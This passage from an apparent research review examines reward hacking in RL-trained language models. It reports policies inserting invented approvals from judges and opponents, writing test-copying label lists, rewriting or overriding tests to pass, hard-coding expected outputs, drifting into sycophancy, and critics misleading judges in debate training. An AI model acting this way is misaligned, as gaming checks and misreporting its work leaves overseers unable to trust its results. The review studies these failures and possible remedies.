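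The policy's solution then included invented approvals from the judge and from an opponent, Bob, who was not taking part. One line reads "Bob can't find flaws." Flash Lite repeated the faulty argument and accepted the answer. The mistake about letter 9 is useless on any other problem, but the policy can add invented approvals to every solution it writes.

The policy used this kind of impersonation in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also learned to use authoritative language and to declare problems flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

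This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. A habit that appears in nearly every answer is also in the correct ones, and reinforcement learning can spread a useless habit that happens to accompany rewarded answers. A direct test would be to remove the invented approvals from the late solutions and have the judge grade them again. If its acceptance rate barely changed, something else was leading it to accept them.

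Exploitation can also carry over to new problems without obvious tricks. Acceptance of held-out answers also rose in Wang's experiments, although the accepted wrong answers mostly contained ordinary mistakes. Zhou argues that a judge without a reference answer scores how plausible a solution looks, not whether it is correct. If so, the policy could exploit the judge through a general skill at writing plausible solutions, which would work just as well on new problems and be harder to find by reading the answers than a particular trick.

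Kenton and colleagues warn that if exploitation generalises this easily, even a few prompts on which the policy can fool the judge may affect its behaviour on many others. They infer this from their explanation and didn't test it by varying the number of such prompts.

### Rival explanations

Kenton and colleagues didn't test any alternatives to their explanation. At least four are plausible, and the analysis here concerns what each would predict.

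Compression is the most serious problem, because it would make part of the finding a measurement artefact. Under RLVR, the reward gap is nearly the same as the accuracy gap. A lenient judge shrinks the measured gap, according to the formula given earlier, and the judge becomes more lenient as the model learns to exploit it during training.

Compression could also explain the result from training on 20% of the data. Suppose the smaller dataset widens the accuracy gap from 5 points to 20 in both arms, and only 30% of an accuracy gap shows up in the judge's reward. The RLVR reward gap then grows by 15 points and the judge reward gap by 4.5. An observer would conclude that the judge-trained policy generalises better, although both policies lost the same amount of accuracy on new problems.

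Comparing accuracy on training and validation problems within the judge arm would settle this. A gap as large as RLVR's would favour compression, and a small one would favour the explanation from recurring errors. Kenton and colleagues plot both accuracies but compare the arms only in terms of reward. They do remark that the judge-trained policy's validation accuracy suffered on the smaller dataset, which suggests that the judge's scores did not reflect at least some of the accuracy gap.

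The second alternative explanation is a lack of headroom. Rewards can't exceed 1, so if a judge accepts 91% of held-out answers, as in Wang's case, training reward can be at most nine points higher. A policy that solves 77% of held-out problems leaves room for a gap of 23 points. This explanation is only partly separate from the idea that exploitation carries over to held-out problems, because that carry-over may be why validation reward is near the ceiling. Comparing the gaps early in training, before either reward is high, would distinguish the two. If the judge's gap is already smaller then, the ceiling isn't the cause.

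A judge's verdicts vary from sample to sample, and a third possibility is that this noise makes individual answers harder to memorise. Averaging eight votes removes much of the noise, though. For a solution that the judge accepts half the time, it reduces the standard deviation of the reward from 0.5 to 0.18.

In their main experiment, Plesner and colleagues tested the effects of noise by reversing the test results for a whole group of answers at a chosen rate, drawing new errors every time a problem came up. Average held-out scores late in training stayed within one point of the noise-free score of 0.890 at noise rates up to 20%, and were 2.0 points lower at 30%. At 20%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The researchers say this doesn't show that noise prevents overfitting, and held-out scores alone couldn't show that.

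One result is weak evidence for the idea. In the same study, a Llama model peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505 with clean rewards, but with 10% noise it fell less, from 0.651 to 0.542. The noisy result comes from a single run.

Noise could also shrink the gap by slowing learning. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models RLVR with a checker that makes mistakes. The outcome depends on J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and noise mainly changes how long this takes. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. At any given step, a policy trained on a noisy reward would therefore have learned less and had less opportunity to overfit. Comparing the two arms after equal improvement, rather than after the same number of steps, would remove this effect. Slower learning can't explain why accuracy in the judge arm eventually fell.

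The last alternative explanation is that memorising answers raises reward less under a judge than under an answer checker, which would narrow the train-test gap in both reward and accuracy. An answer checker scores only the final answer, so a policy that has memorised "704" for the letters problem gets full reward whatever reasoning it writes. A judge without the reference answer has to solve the problem to recognise 704 as correct, and Flash Lite failed to solve about a third of the problems. Such a judge may score a memorised correct answer with a weak argument no higher than a wrong answer with a strong one.

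Both this explanation and the one based on recurring errors may be true. Giving the judge the reference answers would help to tell them apart. Memorised answers would then earn full reward again, while the model could still exploit any remaining flaws in the judge on new problems.

### One run on private problems

The comparison includes only one RLVR run. Kenton and colleagues expected less variation between RLVR runs because the checker's rewards are deterministic, but the policy's answers are still random, and a second run might have had a different gap. The run's training reward also began to fall about 40% of the way through, so the size of the gap depends on when one measures it. Kenton and colleagues plot the gap but don't report a figure for it.

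Neither the problems nor the training algorithm is public, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly. They also can't check whether any validation problems are close copies of training problems, which would make both gaps look too small.

*PIPer* (2025) offers partial support from a different task. It trained models to write scripts that set up software environments, using a language model to assign the reward. Validation reward rose substantially by step 45, and the gap between training and validation reward stayed small. But the experiment has no matching run with verified rewards, and 45 steps may be too few for a gap to appear.

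Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a follow-up on the gap as of early December 2026. The paper promised further investigation, but the plans in Kenton and colleagues' blog post concern debate on tasks without checkable answers and ways to stop the critic from exploiting the judge.

### Why other RLVR experiments found almost no gap

A large RLVR gap seems to conflict with the near-zero Oracle Performance Gap that Chen and colleagues found. If RLVR had caused much memorisation, their policies trained on the test problems should have had a clear advantage.

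Competition problems are harder than most of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, but a hard dataset is not enough to produce a gap. On DeepScaleR, one of their benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model still failed more than half of the test problems after ordinary training. Training on those test problems instead added only 0.3 points.

The length of training is a better candidate explanation. Chen and colleagues made five passes over the data, sampled five answers per problem, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a run where overfitting appeared only after the fifth pass. From then on, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed near 72%. The final gap of five points means little because the two sets contain different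 problems, but its growth by about eight points suggests overfitting. During the run, the share of training spent on problems the policy already solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%.

The size of the gap also depends on which checkpoint is measured. Tan's program-verification run had almost no gap at its best checkpoint but a large one at the end of training. Chen and colleagues' procedure is similar to measuring at the best checkpoint, whereas Kenton and colleagues compared whole training curves. A large gap late in one experiment is therefore consistent with almost none at the best checkpoint of another.

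Two other differences matter less than they might seem. Chen and colleagues used a KL penalty, which might limit memorisation, but the gaps were similarly small when they varied its strength. Contamination could also hide a gap. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* found signs that training brings back memorised answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, weaker signs in a Qwen3 model, and none in Llama or OLMo models. But Chen and colleagues also found a gap near zero with a Llama model, so contamination probably isn't the whole explanation.

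The effect of policy size remains untested. A Flash-class Gemini model is probably much larger than a 7-billion-parameter model and may be able to memorise more problems in fewer passes.

### Exploits that work on other questions

A random split tests only whether an exploit works on new problems of the same kind. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) found one that carried over to a different dataset. While comparing reward mixtures, Su trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, where each question requires several facts. GPT-4o supplied the reward by comparing the model's answers with the reference answers. GPT-4o also graded the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training.

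For about 400 steps, the judge marked roughly 5% of the SimpleQA answers as correct, then the figure rose to about 95% within a few hundred steps. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, the judge marked 31.3% of answers as correct, and Su doesn't explain the difference. Either way, the model hadn't learned the facts. Only 6.7% of its answers on the fixed sample contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% before training, a difference of two questions.

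On HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, GPT-4o accepted 50.7% of answers, but only 16.0% of answers contained the reference answer. That gap is about 35 points, compared with about 25 on the unfamiliar dataset. Searching for the reference answer can miss correct answers that use other words, but it can hardly miss that many.

The trained model had begun writing longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections of context, which it often made up. To test whether the layout itself influenced the judge, Su asked two other models to reformat existing answers without changing their content, then had GPT-4o regrade them.

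| Percentage accepted by GPT-4o | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by a newer OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, untrained model | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| SimpleQA, trained model | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| HotpotQA, untrained model | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| HotpotQA, trained model | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

Layout alone raised the untrained model's SimpleQA score by 12 to 15 points, about half of the 26 points that training added. The made-up context may account for much of the rest. Reformatted answers from the untrained model never scored as high as the trained model's answers, so Su goes too far in concluding that the trained model's high scores come entirely from its formatting. The reformatting models may also have corrected some facts despite their instructions, and Su doesn't report checking the reformatted answers against the reference answers.

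The judge's bias toward structured answers therefore held on two datasets, as the explanation from recurring errors requires. Of the 16 runs in Su's comparison, 12 used GPT-4o's verdicts on HotpotQA as at least part of the reward, but only this run's policy learned to exploit the bias.

Exploits of automatic checkers can also generalise to new tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to cheat in a small coding environment also cheated on HumanEval programming problems and, less often, on harder LeetCode problems. Kenton and colleagues' answer checker had a reference answer for each problem and probably offered no general shortcut, whereas a program that a policy can exploit in the same way on many tasks has a recurring flaw. The contrast in their experiment is therefore not simply between judges and programs.

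### From one kind of exploitation to another

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that exploitation can spread to behaviour that training never rewarded. They trained a policy to exploit a frozen reward model in one area and then tested it in others. After training only on code, where the policy could pass visible tests without solving the problem, its rate of sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training only on sycophancy raised the rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

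A shared flaw in the judge doesn't readily explain this, because hard-coding a test's expected output and agreeing with a mistaken user are very different behaviours. Beigi and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise exploitation from the reward model's internal activity. A detector trained on sycophancy worked fairly well on excessive length, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62 (0.5 is guessing), yet code produced the strongest spillover into other behaviour. The policy may have acquired a broader tendency to look for whatever earns reward.

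The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* favours this interpretation. It cites work where models trained on harmless examples of reward hacking then exploited new environments, and another study where models that learned exploits in realistic coding tasks later showed sabotage-like behaviour.

Beigi and colleagues' percentages probably overstate the effect of ordinary training. Their policy earned extra reward for evading a detector that was learning to catch it, which encouraged exploits more strongly than training on a judge's score alone would. They also compared the policy with the model before any reinforcement learning, so some of the increase in sycophancy could come from reinforcement learning on code in general. Training a policy on the same problems with a reward it couldn't exploit would show how much.

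## Reasoning that passes the check but does not transfer

An answer checker verifies only the final answer. A correct answer is evidence, but not proof, that the model used a method that works on other problems too. If a developer wants such a method, even an accurate checker gives a proxy reward.

A policy can earn that reward without a general method. It may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, like a student who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. It may find a shortcut that the checker accepts as a solution. Or it may reason correctly, but only on problems like those in its training data.

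Faulty reasoning is usually the easiest of these to detect. Crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, instead of 1/2, so a checker with enough problems will penalise the habit. A shortcut that works on every problem leaves no train-validation gap, just as a judge's recurring errors don't. A method that works only on familiar problems also leaves no gap if the held-out problems are familiar.

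### Lists instead of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a shortcut that works on every problem. Each problem describes some trains and the cars they pull, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the labels by the trains' features.

In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. One correct answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car:

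`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

T and C stand for any train and any car. A model can also just copy out the labels:

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

This list gives both trains the right label, so a checker that only compares labels accepts it, even though the list gives no way to label a third train.

Helff and colleagues detect such lists by renaming the trains and cars, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking the same answer again. They call this isomorphic perturbation testing.

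| | Original task | Renamed task |
|---|---|---|
| Train with a red car, goes east | train0, with car0 | t1, with c1 |
| Train with a blue car, goes west | train1, with car1 | t2, with c2 |
| "East if it has a red car" | passes | passes |
| "train0 east, train1 west" | passes | fails |

Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original task but fails once the trains are renamed. An answer that lists trains by name fails because the renamed task has no train0. The real rule still passes because it identifies trains by their features, such as having a red car, and renaming doesn't change those.

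Renaming distinguishes rules from lists, but a bad rule can still pass. "A train goes east unless it has a blue car" also passes both checks, though it disagrees with the red-car rule about a train whose only car is green. We need to test the two rules on new trains to choose between them.

### Which models took the shortcut

Each model attempted each of 1,000 tasks once, with 250 tasks at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows the number of shortcuts, and its last column shows the share of hard tasks that the model solved with a rule that still worked after renaming.

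| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1, 32 billion | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3, 32 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
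| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A checker that only compared labels would have passed GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, on about 77% of the hard tasks and GPT-5, the largest, on about 50%. Yet nano found a real rule for only 3% of those tasks.

More than 90% of shortcuts came from medium and hard tasks, where real rules are harder to find. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it reasoned for longer, but the share of hard tasks it solved also rose from 8% to 44%, which means much of the extra reasoning went into real solutions.

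Some lists were phrased as rules. GPT-5 once answered that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, and then named each car. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may reward hiding the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a rule, so the model phrased its list as one.

Eight other models took no shortcuts, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR. The table supports a weaker conclusion. Every model that took shortcuts had RLVR training (the researchers presume this for OpenAI's models), but both OLMo-3 models also had it and took none. The Ministral models also had fewer chances to pass by any route, because only about half of their answers had valid syntax. Comparing the two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models is more informative, because OLMo-3.1 had the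 same kind of RLVR training as OLMo-3 for longer. OLMo-3.1 took 13 shortcuts and OLMo-3 took none, though 13 in 1,000 is still rare.

### Changing only the checker

Comparisons between finished models can't isolate the effect of the reward, so Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. The only difference was that the checker used the original names for one copy and new names for the other. The team tracked both scores for each copy, out of a maximum of 10.

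In the run with the original names, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the score under the original names kept rising while the score under the new names levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the run with the new names, the two scores stayed together throughout.

This experiment has one run per checker on one kind of task, but it is much better evidence about the reward than the model comparison, because the shortcut became common only when the checker couldn't detect it. The checker is a deterministic program rather than a judge, but it still produces a judge-truth gap because it has a recurring error that a policy can exploit on every prompt.

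### A correct method that the policy abandons

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) describes a failure that a better checker wouldn't fix. Each prompt contains a target output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another. The policy has to find several different inputs that produce the target. The checker runs the function on every proposed input and lowers the score for extra guesses, so a policy can't earn full reward without correct inputs.

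In one example, the function gives the difference between each digit and the next, wrapping around at the end, and the target output is 22. The policy can reason that the two digits must differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 are valid inputs. Pang and Wang call this derivation. The alternative is enumeration, where the policy guesses whole strings and tests them one by one.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained with GRPO on 18 functions. The problems required two inputs and used targets of four to six digits. On six new functions of the same kind, the model scored about 91% and used derivation in 85% of its answers. By the usual held-out test, it had learned a general method.

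The researchers then tested the policy on less familiar problems. When the prompts required three to six inputs instead of two, accuracy stayed above 80%. When the functions produced outputs longer or shorter than their inputs, accuracy fell to 6%, and the policy used derivation in only 48% of its answers. In most failures across the harder tests, the policy looped through guesses until it ran out of tokens.

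The policy hadn't exploited the checker, since the inputs that earned reward were correct. It could also use a better strategy, as it did on most familiar problems. Pang and Wang found a hint that it selected its strategy out of habit. A simple classifier could predict the strategy from the policy's internal activity at the very start of its reasoning, before it had written any analysis of the function. However, the policy had already processed the prompt by then, so its selection may still have depended on the function.

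### Training on reversible functions

The remedy was to replace half the training problems with reversible functions, where each output comes from exactly one input. Guessing whole strings almost never finds that input, so deriving it becomes much more valuable.

Over three runs on the functions that change the length, the share of answers using derivation averaged 93% with the mixed training and 48% without it. Accuracy averaged 21.7% with the mixed training and 5.3% without it. Both policies scored 91% to 92% on the familiar kind of problem, so an ordinary held-out test would not have shown which one would transfer better.

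When Pang and Wang added the same number of ordinary functions instead of reversible ones, the policy did no better, so greater variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. Choosing the right strategy wasn't enough either. The improved policy used derivation almost every time and still failed on most of these problems. Raising the share of reversible functions to three quarters led to still more derivation but lower accuracy. That policy made more mistakes in carrying out the derivation, and it sometimes gave too few answers, probably because reversible functions require only one.

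The experiment shows that a policy can abandon a sound method, but not how often this happens. Pang and Wang chose a model for which the task was hard but learnable. A Llama model reached only 27% on familiar problems after training, while a newer Qwen model reached 98% within 20 steps. The mixed policy averaged 39.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.9% for the original policy, but most of that lead comes from small competition sets where one problem changes the score by about three points.

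### Which strategies extend to harder problems

Pang and Wang explain the difference between the strategies by how much each step narrows the search. If a problem has N candidate answers and C of them are correct, finding a correct one takes

D = log₂(N / C)

bits of information. If a strategy gains at most B bits per step, it needs at least D / B steps.

If only one five-digit input is correct, there are 100,000 candidates, so D is about 16.6 bits. An equation that fixes one digit rules out nine tenths of the remaining candidates and gains 3.3 bits, so derivation takes about five steps. Guessing rules out one string at a time and takes 50,000 attempts on average. For a ten-digit input, derivation takes about ten steps, while guessing takes five billion attempts on average, so guessing is slow on short problems but impractical on long ones.

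The other half of the theory concerns how a reward for the final answer can favour good steps along the way. If p is the policy's chance of eventually succeeding, the average credit for writing a token is

credit = p after the token − p before the token

An equation that raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5 receives an average credit of 0.3. Rejecting one wrong guess receives almost none because it barely changes that chance. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but Pang and Wang show that, with large groups, its average update credits tokens in proportion to these average credits. The difference between using equations and guessing is larger with reversible functions because a guess is so unlikely to succeed.

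This explains what the policy learns on its training problems, but not why a policy that had learned to use derivation on most of them stopped using it on unfamiliar functions. Two further experiments support the idea that tighter constraints encourage derivation. Cutting the token limit from about 8,000 to 5,000 increased its use, and so did ruling out certain digits in the prompt. Neither change raised accuracy as consistently as the mixed training did.

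### Following a rule or remembering one

Chen and colleagues tested transfer by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite problems from the MATH benchmark so that each stated a false mathematical rule. They counted an answer as correct only if the policy had followed that rule.

The usual way to count a number's divisors is to factor it into primes, add one to each exponent and multiply the results. Since 12 is 2² × 3¹, it has 3 × 2 = 6 divisors. The instructions in one rewritten problem were to add the results instead of multiplying them, which gives 5. The policy factored 12 correctly but did not apply the new rule, and answered 6.

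The 7-billion-parameter policy scored 74.8% on ordinary problems but 41.2% on the rewritten ones. The 3-billion-parameter policy fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Faulty problems explain little of the drop, since three reviewers judged about 93% of a sample of 50 to be unambiguous and about 95% to be solvable.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite what they know instead of reasoning. But they didn't test the models on the rewritten problems before reinforcement learning, when the models had already learned the usual rules. The habit may come entirely from pretraining. Reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics does not penalize this habit, because following the stated rule and recalling the usual one lead to the same answer and the same reward.

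### Cheating that carries over to other code

In *Countdown-Code*, the policy can edit the test that checks its answer. The policy gets some numbers and a target, and has to combine the numbers into an expression that equals the target. It works with two files, one for the expression and one for the test. It earns the reward whenever the test passes, even if it has changed the target or rewritten the test so that anything passes. Khalifa and colleagues separately check each expression against the original problem.

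Only two of eight models learned to cheat when the team trained them directly with reinforcement learning. The team then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before repeating the reinforcement learning. All these solutions passed the test, but about 1.2%, fewer than 200, did so by cheating. In the final evaluation, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model cheated on 96% of problems, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model still almost never cheated.

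The team repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 after removing the cheating solutions. The reward still had the loophole, but the policy hardly used it and solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than under any other remedy the team tried. Most models therefore needed examples of the loophole's use, as well as the loophole itself, to learn to exploit it. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy already produces it fairly often.

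The cheating also spread to HumanEval, where the policy could see up to three of each problem's tests but not the rest. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5, and from 4% to 41% for a version specialised in code. Qwen2.5 had cheated on the training task almost entirely by overriding the test, but on HumanEval the models copied expected outputs into their code. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit tests and not just one trick.

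The size of the effect is less certain. Another language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial. The share also counts only solutions that passed the visible tests, so it can rise if a policy solves fewer problems honestly, even when it cheats no more often.

### Whether imitation can generalise

Cheating spread from one coding task to another after both imitation and reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about which method better helps useful skills spread. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning does. They compared the methods on synthetic tasks and trained without long written reasoning. Later studies reported a similar pattern for mathematics.

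Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reply that the outcome depends on the length of training, the examples and the model. They fine-tuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was much better at mathematics, but its scores in other areas had risen only a little or fallen. Over eight passes, most of those scores dipped and then rose above their starting level, so a researcher who stopped after one pass would have concluded that imitation doesn't generalise.

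The examples mattered just as much. The table gives the same model's scores after training on different sets of about 20,000 examples.

| Training examples | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
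| The same problems with short solutions by people | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

Removing the exploratory reasoning eliminated most of the gains, even though the problems, final explanations and answers stayed the same. Training on the game raised the science score by nine points, although the game teaches almost no science. Habits such as checking a result and backtracking from a dead end are most likely what transferred. The short human-written solutions varied in quality and often skipped steps, and training on them made the model much worse at coding.

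Model size mattered too. With the same data and settings, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every benchmark. Its answers stayed long, which suggests that it had copied the style of careful reasoning without learning to reason carefully.

After training on long reasoning in mathematics alone, the models also complied with harmful requests more often. For the 14-billion-parameter model, 67% of answers contained a justification for not refusing, such as that the request was for educational purposes. The figure was 6% before training and 31% after training without the long reasoning.

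Ren and colleagues also compared imitation with GRPO on the same base model and problems, with the same number of updates, and imitation did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two methods used different amounts of computation. The imitating model also learned from a stronger model's solutions, while the GRPO policy learned only from its own attempts. In the matched-data study described earlier, Hou and colleagues likewise found that much of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage came from the number of answers.

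The original claim therefore still holds under some conditions, such as brief training, terse or poor examples, and small models. Ren and colleagues show that imitation can generalise under better conditions, but not that it generalises better than reinforcement learning.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, studied how far reinforcement learning generalises in agents, which act over many steps in a simulated environment. They trained Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. Skills transferred well within an environment but much less across environments. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained only on easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, improved from 17.4 to 77.5 on the hard ones. Agents of that size gained about 41 points on average in the environment they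 trained in and 3.4 points in the others.

Individual results differ widely from the average. Training in SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine, raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both tasks reward precise searches. Training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered the score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. Training an agent in BabyAI with the list hidden could test this.

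In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama agents with 8 billion parameters in one of four environments at a time, from two different starting points. Success in the other environments fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. The two studies' results differ even for the same pair of environments. After training in ALFWorld, a simulated household, Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent improved its WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3, while one of Liu and colleagues' agents fell from 34.4 to 15.2.

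The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. The Llama model could barely use WebShop, so Liu and colleagues first trained it there for 20 steps. When its score later fell, it was losing a skill it had just acquired, whereas Xi and colleagues' agent had no earlier WebShop training to forget. Such forgetting isn't inevitable, since an agent that Xi and colleagues had trained fully in WebShop kept almost all of its skill after further training in another environment.

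Earlier training to imitate examples of a task can also protect that skill when the model is later trained on another task. Liu and colleagues' second starting point was a model with extra fine-tuning on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and a simulated laboratory. After training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, this model's WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 34.0, while the score of the model without the extra fine-tuning fell from 34.4 to 15.0. The extra fine-tuning did not protect performance on Sokoban, which was not among the examples. After training in WebShop, the Sokoban score fell from 14.1 to 9.0 with the extra fine-tuning and barely changed without it.

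Liu and colleagues then added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the agent's training observations without changing the tasks or rewards. After training in ALFWorld with these details, the agent from the first starting point scored 23.8 in WebShop, up from 15.2 without them, but its Sokoban score fell from 14.0 to 11.2. The improvement in WebShop suggests that some of the original loss came from training on observations that were too uniform.

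### Separating a bad reward from narrow data

A low score on unfamiliar problems can't show whether the reward or the training data caused the failure. The most informative experiments change one and hold the other constant, either by using a stricter checker on the same training problems or by using different training data with the same checker. If the failure disappears, whichever one was changed had caused it.

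| Failure | Likely source | Experiment that tests this |
|---|---|---|
| Listing labels instead of finding a rule | Reward | Rename the objects in the checker only (Helff and colleagues) |
| Guessing on unfamiliar functions | Narrow data | Add reversible functions under the same checker (Pang and Wang) |
| Rewriting the test | Reward, with examples of cheating making it far more common | Remove the examples and keep the loophole (*Countdown-Code*) |
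| Ignoring a stated rule | Unknown, possibly pretraining | Score the untrained model on the same problems (not yet done) |
| Failing in WebShop after training in BabyAI | Probably narrow data | Hide the list of actions during training (not yet done) |

The case of the rewritten test shows why a single change can mislead about the cause of cheating. Removing the examples of cheating from the data nearly eliminated the behaviour in Qwen2.5, but two other models found the same loophole without any examples, and a policy that can't edit the test can't cheat this way. Training with each combination of strict or lax checker and clean or contaminated examples would show how much the lax checker and the contaminated examples each contribute, and whether they make each other's effects worse.

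## Ways to keep a policy from fitting one judge

A policy overfits to one judge when the same judging errors earn reward at every step. A stronger judge makes fewer of these errors, and a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move toward exploiting them. An audit of exposure before training can predict which known flaw the policy will exploit first. A checker that renames objects closes one loophole. Other remedies act during training, by adding an opponent, varying what the judge scores, combining judges, stopping early or changing the judge as the policy changes.

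### Adding a critic

In debate training, the judge reads an argument against each answer before deciding. In Kenton and colleagues' main version, the policy plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who writes a critique. The frozen judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. If Alice's reward is r, Bob's is 1 − r. The two roles share weights, so a policy that becomes better at mathematics may also become better at finding mistakes. A developer would deploy only Alice's first answer, since Bob's role is only to make the reward more accurate.

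The critic raised peak validation accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the 4.7-point gap to RLVR. Accuracy then stayed near its peak for many more steps instead of falling. For a developer without reference answers, that stability matters more than the two-point gain.

Some of the stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. But accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held, so the policy did have time to get worse. A run without the critic at the same low learning rate would show how much the critic contributed.

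The critic helped less when the judge was weaker, but Kenton and colleagues made up for much of the loss by letting Alice answer Bob's critique. With this rebuttal, the weakened judge described earlier led to almost the same validation accuracy as the normal judge without one. The rebuttal did not improve accuracy with the normal judge.

Simpler changes to the judging failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the policy exploited it faster than when it judged one solution at a time. When Alice had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and declined faster.

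### When the critic exploits the judge

Bob also earns reward by persuading the judge, so Bob can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew long and won on almost every prompt, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. The successful runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Even then, Bob used capital letters and bold type, and invented quotations against the weakened judge. The limit also prevents Bob from explaining a subtle error at length, which a judge may need on a hard problem.

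A dishonest critic doesn't necessarily ruin Alice's training. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and Bob's exaggerated attacks cut these rates to 50% and 10%. The judge now makes more mistakes if most solutions are correct, but a correct solution is still much more likely to earn reward than a wrong one. Training fails only if Bob becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects nearly every solution, because the solutions in a group then all earn the same reward.

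This may explain the results of a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). Solutions became more accurate under debate there too, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the policy in that experiment could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The two experiments also used different models and judges, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered.

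It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn during training. In Kenton and colleagues' early tests, a frozen critic did no better than no critic. They also cite Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by selecting the best of several attempts and found that a critic helped but that optimising it added little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which studied debate without training, found that debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge's own ability did not predict whether debate would help.

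### Whether persuasion transfers to another judge

In an earlier experiment, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) directly tested whether debaters learn to persuade one particular judge (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to debate questions about short stories. Each debater defended one of two answers, and the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. For comparison, the researchers also trained "consultants", which argued for an assigned answer with no opponent.

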